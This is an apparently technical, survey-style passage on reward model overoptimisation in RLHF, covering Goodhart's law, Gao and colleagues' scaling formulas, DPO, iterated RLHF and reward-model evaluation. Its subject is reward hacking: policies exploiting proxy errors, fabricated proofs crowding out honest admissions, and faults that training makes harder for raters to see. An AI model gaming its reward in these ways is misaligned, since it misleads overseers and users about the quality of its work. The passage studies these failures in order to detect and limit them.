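Early optimisation mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones, which the proxy correctly scores higher. Once the mediocre outputs are gone, optimisation can raise the proxy reward only by replacing good outputs with bad ones that the proxy scores higher. The average true reward drops below its starting value when β is less than about 0.008. Best-of-n follows the same course, with the average true reward falling from 0.84 for best-of-4 to 0.47 for best-of-100.

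This fits Garrabrant's description of extremal Goodhart. Very high proxy values can coincide with low true values without spoiling the overall correlation, if such cases are rare. The reference policy itself sometimes produces the bad output. Someone comparing random pairs would see it in about 4% of them, and could easily attribute a few odd results to noisy labels.

Which outputs a proxy misjudges matters more than the average size of its errors. Wahi works through an example with five outputs. One proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs, and as optimisation pressure increased, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. With a different proxy, which overrated the most common output even though it was worthless, the true reward fell from the start. This second proxy was poor even before optimisation, when its correlation with the true reward was already negative.

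### The proxy compression hypothesis

In their survey, Wang and colleagues explain such errors with what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features, including truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into one score, so very different outputs can receive the same score. Optimisation amplifies the resulting errors. The evaluator and the policy also adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, and Wang and colleagues argue that this often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

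In one of the survey's examples, a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score. This doesn't favour the fabrication, but it can still do harm if fabrications are easier to produce. Suppose that, on a hard problem, a policy gives a valid proof 1% of the time, a fabricated proof 9% of the time, and otherwise says that it can't solve the problem. If both kinds of proof score 1 and the admission scores 0, optimisation multiplies the probabilities of both proofs by the same factor. Under strong optimisation, 90% of the answers are fabricated proofs and the honest admissions have disappeared.

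Much of the hypothesis restates Manheim and Garrabrant's older scheme. The survey's "feature-level" exploitation, in which a policy exaggerates traits with no causal link to success, is largely causal Goodhart. The survey also describes policies that move into regions where the evaluator extrapolates poorly, which is extremal Goodhart, and policies that manipulate evaluators and their surroundings, which is adversarial Goodhart. However, compression explains why a proxy would contain errors, which Manheim and Garrabrant mostly take as given.

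Optimising a proxy does harm when the proxy wrongly ranks outputs that optimisation will reach. Reducing many features to one score doesn't by itself cause this, so the survey goes too far when it calls overoptimisation "a structural guarantee" for compressed objectives. Wahi points out that a single number can preserve the whole ranking that a task needs. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output, but maximising it does no harm. Wang and colleagues themselves write the true objective as a single number for each output.

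The more useful addition is that the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models, and in all the calculations above, the measure stays fixed while others respond to it. In practice, developers may collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, which can remove old errors and introduce new ones. Wahi therefore separates cases where only the policy adapts from cases where both do, since a defence that works in one may fail in the other. The hypothesis has a name for this process but no equation, and it does not predict how far a policy can be optimised against a particular evaluator before the true reward falls.

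## How far can a reward model be optimised before the true reward falls?

To find the point where more optimisation starts to lower the true reward, researchers must score the policy's outputs at many levels of optimisation pressure, with enough scores at each level to detect small differences in quality. Collecting that many human labels is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They summarised the results in two short formulas that later researchers have tested and extended.

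### The gold-model experiment

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model scored them. The higher-scoring answer was always labelled as the preferred one. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

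They then optimised policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore about one standard deviation better than the reference policy's average. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

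OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates best-of-n performance at many values of n from one large pool of answers to each prompt, instead of drawing new answers for each n. It ranks the answers by proxy reward, then weights each answer's gold score by the probability that it would rank first among n answers picked at random from the pool. In a pool of four with n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so their gold scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

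The results are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward on a single prompt can change erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model is evidently unreliable on riddles, since it scored the potholes answer slightly above the sponge, but the experiment only needs a fixed standard to measure the proxies against.

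### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that two formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b are positive, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method and proxy. A larger a means the gold reward rises faster at first, and a larger b means it starts to fall sooner.

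The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. The true reward is back at its starting value when the expression in brackets reaches zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
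| Gold reward at the peak | a²/4b | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d where all gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |
| KL divergence there, as a multiple of the peak's | 4 | e², or about 7.4 |

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n (invented numbers). The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or best-of-147. The gain is gone at 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million draws per prompt, so nobody is likely to do it by accident. Reinforcement learning can lose the gain much more easily. It does so at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, and without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so getting there would take only about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching the peak.

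Both curves are fairly flat near the top. According to the formulas, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 91% of the best possible gain under best-of-n and 95% under reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 83% and 92%, respectively. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late by the same factor.

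The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new results followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support because they had no comparable advance prediction for it. It also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that problem, but this version extrapolated much worse.

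Neither formula came from a theory, but Gao and colleagues suggested an interpretation. They attributed the gap between the proxy's initial slope and the coefficient *a* to regressional error, and *b* mostly to extremal error. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, but varied too much for a straight line to predict it well. This matters in practice because the proxy reward is the only score a developer can always see.

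### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the dataset at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxies grew. These trends were regular enough to predict the highest gold reward achievable with a proxy of a given size.

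The reinforcement-learning peak is harder to predict because its position depends exponentially on a/b. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and reducing b by a fifth moves it to 20 nats. A modestly better proxy can therefore be optimised much further before the true reward falls, but a small error in estimating b can also put the predicted peak far from the real one.

More data helped too, though a and b didn't follow such tidy trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold reward very little. Repeated passes over the same data barely helped. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out data to 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons brought it to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold reward.

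Larger proxies improved faster beyond the threshold but didn't reach it noticeably earlier. The latter finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues thought it might be an artefact of their set-up. They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this.

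A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy therefore didn't seem to find the proxy's mistakes sooner, as one might expect it to, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

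Policies trained with different KL penalties reached the same gold reward at the same KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as stopping early would have done. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased proxy reward but did not measurably improve gold reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, so even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

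At the same proxy reward, reinforcement learning began with a lower gold reward than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak. It can therefore produce a better policy if training stops before the gold reward falls too far.

### Does the rise and fall appear elsewhere?

The gold model labelled without noise and belonged to the same family as the proxies, so human labels might have produced a different curve. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a simulator for research on human feedback, compared human labels with simulated ones. With human preferences, policies won more comparisons as their proxy reward rose, up to a point, and then won fewer. The simulated annotators reproduced this decline only when the researchers made them vary and err as people do. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt produced no decline. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall without noise, so noise isn't always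 necessary, but it probably makes the fall come sooner.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also shows quality rising and then falling as n increases in ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same problem in robotics. It reports that as n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects actions whose predicted scores are too high.

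A developer could find the peak by raising n until measured quality drops, if quality has only one peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that as n increases, the average true reward changes direction at most once. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or steady decline.

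The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward rises from 0.40 with a single draw to 0.61 for best-of-3, falls to 0.05 for best-of-50 and rises again to 0.63 for best-of-1,000, so it has two turning points. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. That condition is plausible when a proxy works for ordinary outputs and fails for extreme ones, but a developer would have to check it.

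Very large values of n may bring little benefit. Beirami and colleagues proved that the best of n draws scores higher under the reward model than a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is already 91% at n = 10 and reaches 99.9% at n = 1,000. They concluded that values of n below 1,000 can give a very good balance between win rate and KL divergence.

With reinforcement learning, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before the true reward began to fall.

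### How much gain a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from the reference policy, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so extra data doesn't help when the KL divergence K is small, and vice versa.

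They prove this for a simplified world. There is a fixed collection of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The developer chooses M pairs of responses to compare without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so its choices are average on the whole. In this world, no policy can gain more than

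σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part of the limit that depends on K follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. Under the reference policy that amount is a normal draw, so the logarithm comes to at most t²σ²/2. The inequality then says that

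t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). As a check, best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, so the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. The best of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so even with a perfect reward model the gain is just below the limit.

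The part that depends on M comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about responses that were not compared, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the developer knows which of the 2pM suitable compared responses is best, and the gain is then the maximum of about 2pM normal draws. This maximum grows very slowly with M because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare, and a calculation like the previous one shows that it is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

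Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair and ranking them. That is far fewer than 2M responses, but the logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large M and K the gain is smaller by a factor of at most about √2. The same rate holds when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise.

They advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K underuses the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as much data, K could rise by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means roughly ten times as many draws. The rule doesn't give a definite number of nats, though, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 but only 5.7 if p is one in a thousand.

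The formula also predicts that the gain levels off, rather than falls, once K exceeds the limit set by the data. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, so maximising it can't reduce the average true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that are worse than this best estimate, and the new law doesn't predict how steep that decline will be.

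### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, built from the open-weight Qwen3 language models. They took 1,000 prompts from an archive of real user questions, many of them about code or mathematics, and made 300 comparisons for each. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy.

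A straight line in √log M fitted these peaks closely. R², the share of variation that a fit accounts for, was between 0.97 and 0.99 with noiseless labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. Reweighting the answers by exp(proxy reward/β), an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, gave almost the same results. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, with R² between about 0.72 and 0.80, and growth in proportion to M fitted worse still.

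This growth is very slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by 40%. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The experiment doesn't settle whether √log M or log M is the right form. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well with noiseless labels (0.990 against 0.992) and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were noiseless. The two forms are nearly linear functions of each other over this range, so ten points per fit are barely enough to distinguish them. They differ more for very large datasets, where log M would predict a larger value.

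The good fit also doesn't show that the proof explains the results. In the proof, a policy can't gain by choosing a response that nobody has compared. In the experiment, all the evaluation prompts were new, so the proxies' gains came entirely from generalising to answers outside their training data. The theory represents such generalisation only by the number p. Larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so the result may not apply to a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. The advice about K concerns the location of the peak, but the fits concern only its height.

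### Optimising without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It turns round the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so that any policy implies a reward for each output:

implied reward = β · log( policy(y) / reference(y) )

plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict people's choices.

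Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL constraint was weak, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

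The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

Model size mattered more here than policy size did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less and showed little or no decline under IPO. The two findings are compatible because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. However, among models of the same size, those whose implied rewards ranked held-out pairs more accurately didn't write better summaries.

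The problem arises partly because the comparisons don't cover most outputs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which one person prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when the new policy does too. The loss is the same whether they get 50% each or almost nothing, with nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, they saw all three methods move probability to outputs outside the data in this way.

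### Collecting fresh labels in rounds

All these experiments train once on a fixed set of comparisons. Developers can instead stop after a while, collect comparisons on the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds that together cover a distance d. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

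R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The rounds add b·d·log k to the gold reward but don't change the a term, so they don't reduce regressional error. Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak moves to k times the distance and becomes k times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the maximum gain, at 16 times the KL divergence.

That improvement can't continue forever, and the researchers said the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough. It also assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

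In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller proxies. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank each round, but so did the improvements, which began to level off after three rounds. Under the formula, every round could have added as much as the first. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant they tried.

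The design of the rounds made a large difference. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the reference policy every round. Pooling the comparisons helps partly because the reward model sees more data. Restarting departs from the formula, which has each round continue from where the last one stopped. Continuing worked badly because a policy that had overoptimised in the second round could not recover. Its outputs had become less varied, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

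After a single round, the gold reward dropped below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds with restarts, it stayed positive even at such distances, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, a policy whose gold reward peaks at OpenAI's 10 nats would lose all its gain at about 74 nats. So a limit in nats from one combination of models and task is a poor guide to another.

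Meta has repeated the cycle for much longer in a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models and updated the chatbot. They kept each update small enough to avoid overfitting the reward model. They also discarded comparisons whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't rely on those features. They checked the results with a second kind of preference model.

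Seven of the eight versions that Meta released publicly raised engagement in week-long trials against a baseline, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The gains therefore continued well beyond three rounds, the point at which Wolf and colleagues' gains levelled off. Meta did not run a parallel version without fresh labels, so how much the retraining contributed is unknown. The trials also measured how much people used the characters, which was the company's goal, but people can use a chatbot more without being better off.

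## Does a more accurate reward model tolerate more optimisation?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. In practice, accuracy is only loosely related to how much optimisation a model withstands, although a more accurate model should withstand more because it has fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Gao and colleagues, for example, found only weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust. Accuracy is an average over test answers, most of which are ordinary, whereas optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, however rare they are.

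### One error in a million

Suppose that the true rewards of a reference policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reward model scores every output correctly except for one in a million, which is worthless (true reward 0) but gets a score of 2. This model ranks 99.9998% of random pairs correctly. Even a test set of 64,832 comparisons, the size of Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, would have only a 12% chance of containing the bad output. In best-of-n, however, the bad output wins whenever it is among the draws:

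| n | Chance of drawing the bad output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. The best policy here earns 1, so regret is 0.01 at n = 100 and almost 1, the worst possible, at n = 10 million. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases. A policy that always gives the bad output is 13.8 nats from the reference policy, not far beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000.

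Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every output. But they also proved that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

How large the reward model's error can be on an optimised policy's outputs depends on its error on the data and on how much the policy raises the probability of any output. Let ε be the reward model's average squared error on the data, and suppose the optimised policy makes no output more than C times as likely as it is in the data. The average squared error on the policy's outputs is then at most Cε, so the average absolute error is at most √(Cε). In the example, ε is 0.000004. Best-of-100 can make no output more than 100 times as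 likely, which limits the average error to 0.02. For a policy that always gives the bad output, C is one million and the limit is 2, which equals its actual error.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for any learning method, some true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here ε is the squared error of the best reward function that the model can represent, so more data can't reduce it. By this measure a more accurate reward model does tolerate more optimisation, but not much more. Cutting ε to a tenth allows C to be ten times as large for the same bound, which in best-of-n means ten times as many draws, or about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

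Reinforcement learning may take a long time to find such rare errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, in a simplified setting and proves that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely change the trained policy. These methods adjust each output's score inside the policy in proportion to the output's current probability, so the score of an output with a probability of one in a million barely changes at first. This protection weakens as training continues, because the probability below which it applies shrinks exponentially. It also requires that all the misjudged outputs together be rare, which is not true of a reward model that overrates length.

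### Comparing reward functions by the policies they favour

Researchers have also tried to measure a reward model's error in a way that directly reflects regret. Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't do this. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which policies are better, and a reward function and its negative are numerically close if all the rewards are small.

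Tasks with many steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. Suppose a robot gets a bonus for each step towards a door and loses it for each step away. The bonuses cancel over any round trip, so the robot can't gain reward by walking back and forth. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(starting state) whatever the policy does, so they can't change which policy is best.

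*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between two reward functions. EPIC converts both functions to a standard form that removes shaping, then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A small EPIC distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. In experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform, even in unfamiliar environments.

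Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a weakness in that guarantee. EPIC's limit on regret depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be far larger than the difference between the best and worst policies. A policy could therefore stay within the limit and still lose most of what was at stake. Their own distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, also take into account how the environment responds to actions. They standardise each reward function, divide it by its size and then measure how far apart the two results are. If the learned reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1, then

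J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) ≤ U · d · (max J − min J)

where J is a policy's average total true reward, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed fraction of d times the same range. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, against 0.78 for EPIC.

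But the constant U can be large. If the earlier example has exactly a million equally likely outputs, standardising means subtracting the average score and dividing by the overall size. With Euclidean distance, d is then only about 0.007, even though optimising the proxy fully loses everything, so U must be at least 144. If d is instead the largest difference on any single output, it is 2, the maximum possible. Both distances satisfy the theorem, but only the second would reveal the problem. The Euclidean guarantee is even weaker for a language model, which has far more than a million possible outputs.

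EPIC and STARC also need the true reward function for comparison. They are useful in theory and in experiments with a gold reward, but a developer who has only human labels must rely on benchmarks.

### Do benchmark scores predict results after optimisation?

More accurate reward models tend to give better results under light best-of-n sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose among 16 answers from a single policy on seven standard tests. Benchmark scores and test results had a correlation of 0.87. However, best-of-16 is only about 1.8 nats of optimisation, so the result is weak evidence of what happens under strong optimisation.

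The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, even if it had a top benchmark score. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the experiment measured how good a policy could get but not how long it could safely train.

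Other studies found that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to the results of RLHF. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of one language model with nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper on this experiment, reports that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark scores. The training reward rose steadily with both, but one policy's performance collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests.

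Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, whose accuracy on a mixed test set ranged from 46% to 78%. The more accurate reward models produced better policies on that set. But on helpfulness prompts, a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better policy than one with 80%. Together with Malik and colleagues' results, this suggests that accuracy can be used to identify a bad reward model but not to rank decent ones reliably.

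The choice of test answers makes a large difference. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness can stand in for the true reward. It ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proxy reward and the true reward. Its measure of overoptimisation, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, but measuring it took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model.

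They therefore looked for an easier test that would predict γ, and tried 16 designs. One was RewardBench's mathematics section, which pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by an early version of GPT-4. Scores on it explained only about 3% of the variation in γ for one of the policies. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by length or style. When the team had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions and compared each with nine wrong answers from various models, the scores explained 94% of the variation.

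The benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One that explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained 83%. Kim and colleagues interpreted this as an example of Goodhart's law and advised against treating γ as the goal of benchmark design. With only 14 reward models, though, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

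### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but training with the second starts with an update one-fiftieth as strong.

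Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Their result depends on reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among answers that the policy is likely to give. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. A reward model can give widely different scores overall but similar scores to the answers that one particular policy gives, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

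One experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, including one with perfect accuracy but deliberately low variance. All the scores were on a common scale. The perfectly accurate model improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy improved the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These results show that accuracy can mislead, but they come from a handful of reward functions, one of them designed to make the point, so they don't establish how often this happens.

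A more accurate reward model can still withstand more optimisation, even if accuracy doesn't determine how fast the policy learns. In longer runs, policies trained on the proxies stopped improving sooner than those trained on the gold reward, and some could get worse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. In best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

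It also matters which answers developers use to measure accuracy. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on an existing dataset of other models' answers. It was 76% accurate on answers from that dataset but 59% accurate on the policy's own. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, was 63% accurate on the dataset's answers and 66% accurate on the policy's. Reward models of the first kind were less effective for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, even though they would have scored higher on a standard benchmark.

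Some errors can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the best output is worth 1, a much more common mediocre one is worth 0.8 and all others are worth −1. A policy trained on these true rewards first settles on the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues used this idea to design accuracy measures that ignore errors that are probably harmless, and tested them with 13 reward models and four language models. The new measures usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

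### Warning signs during training

No benchmark reliably predicts when the true reward will start to fall, so developers also need to watch for signs of it during training. They can't rely on the proxy reward for this, because it can keep rising while the true reward falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on scores from rubrics (lists of grading criteria). On medical questions, a separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

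Fresh human ratings are the most direct check, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. They can reveal any fault raters can see, but they are less reliable when training has made faults harder to see, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Small declines are also hard to detect, because with 1,000 comparisons between two checkpoints, the win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

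A second reward model is cheaper and can score every checkpoint. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and monitored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer produced gains in the second's. This method detects errors specific to one reward model, but not errors that both models learned from the same raters, such as rewarding flattery.

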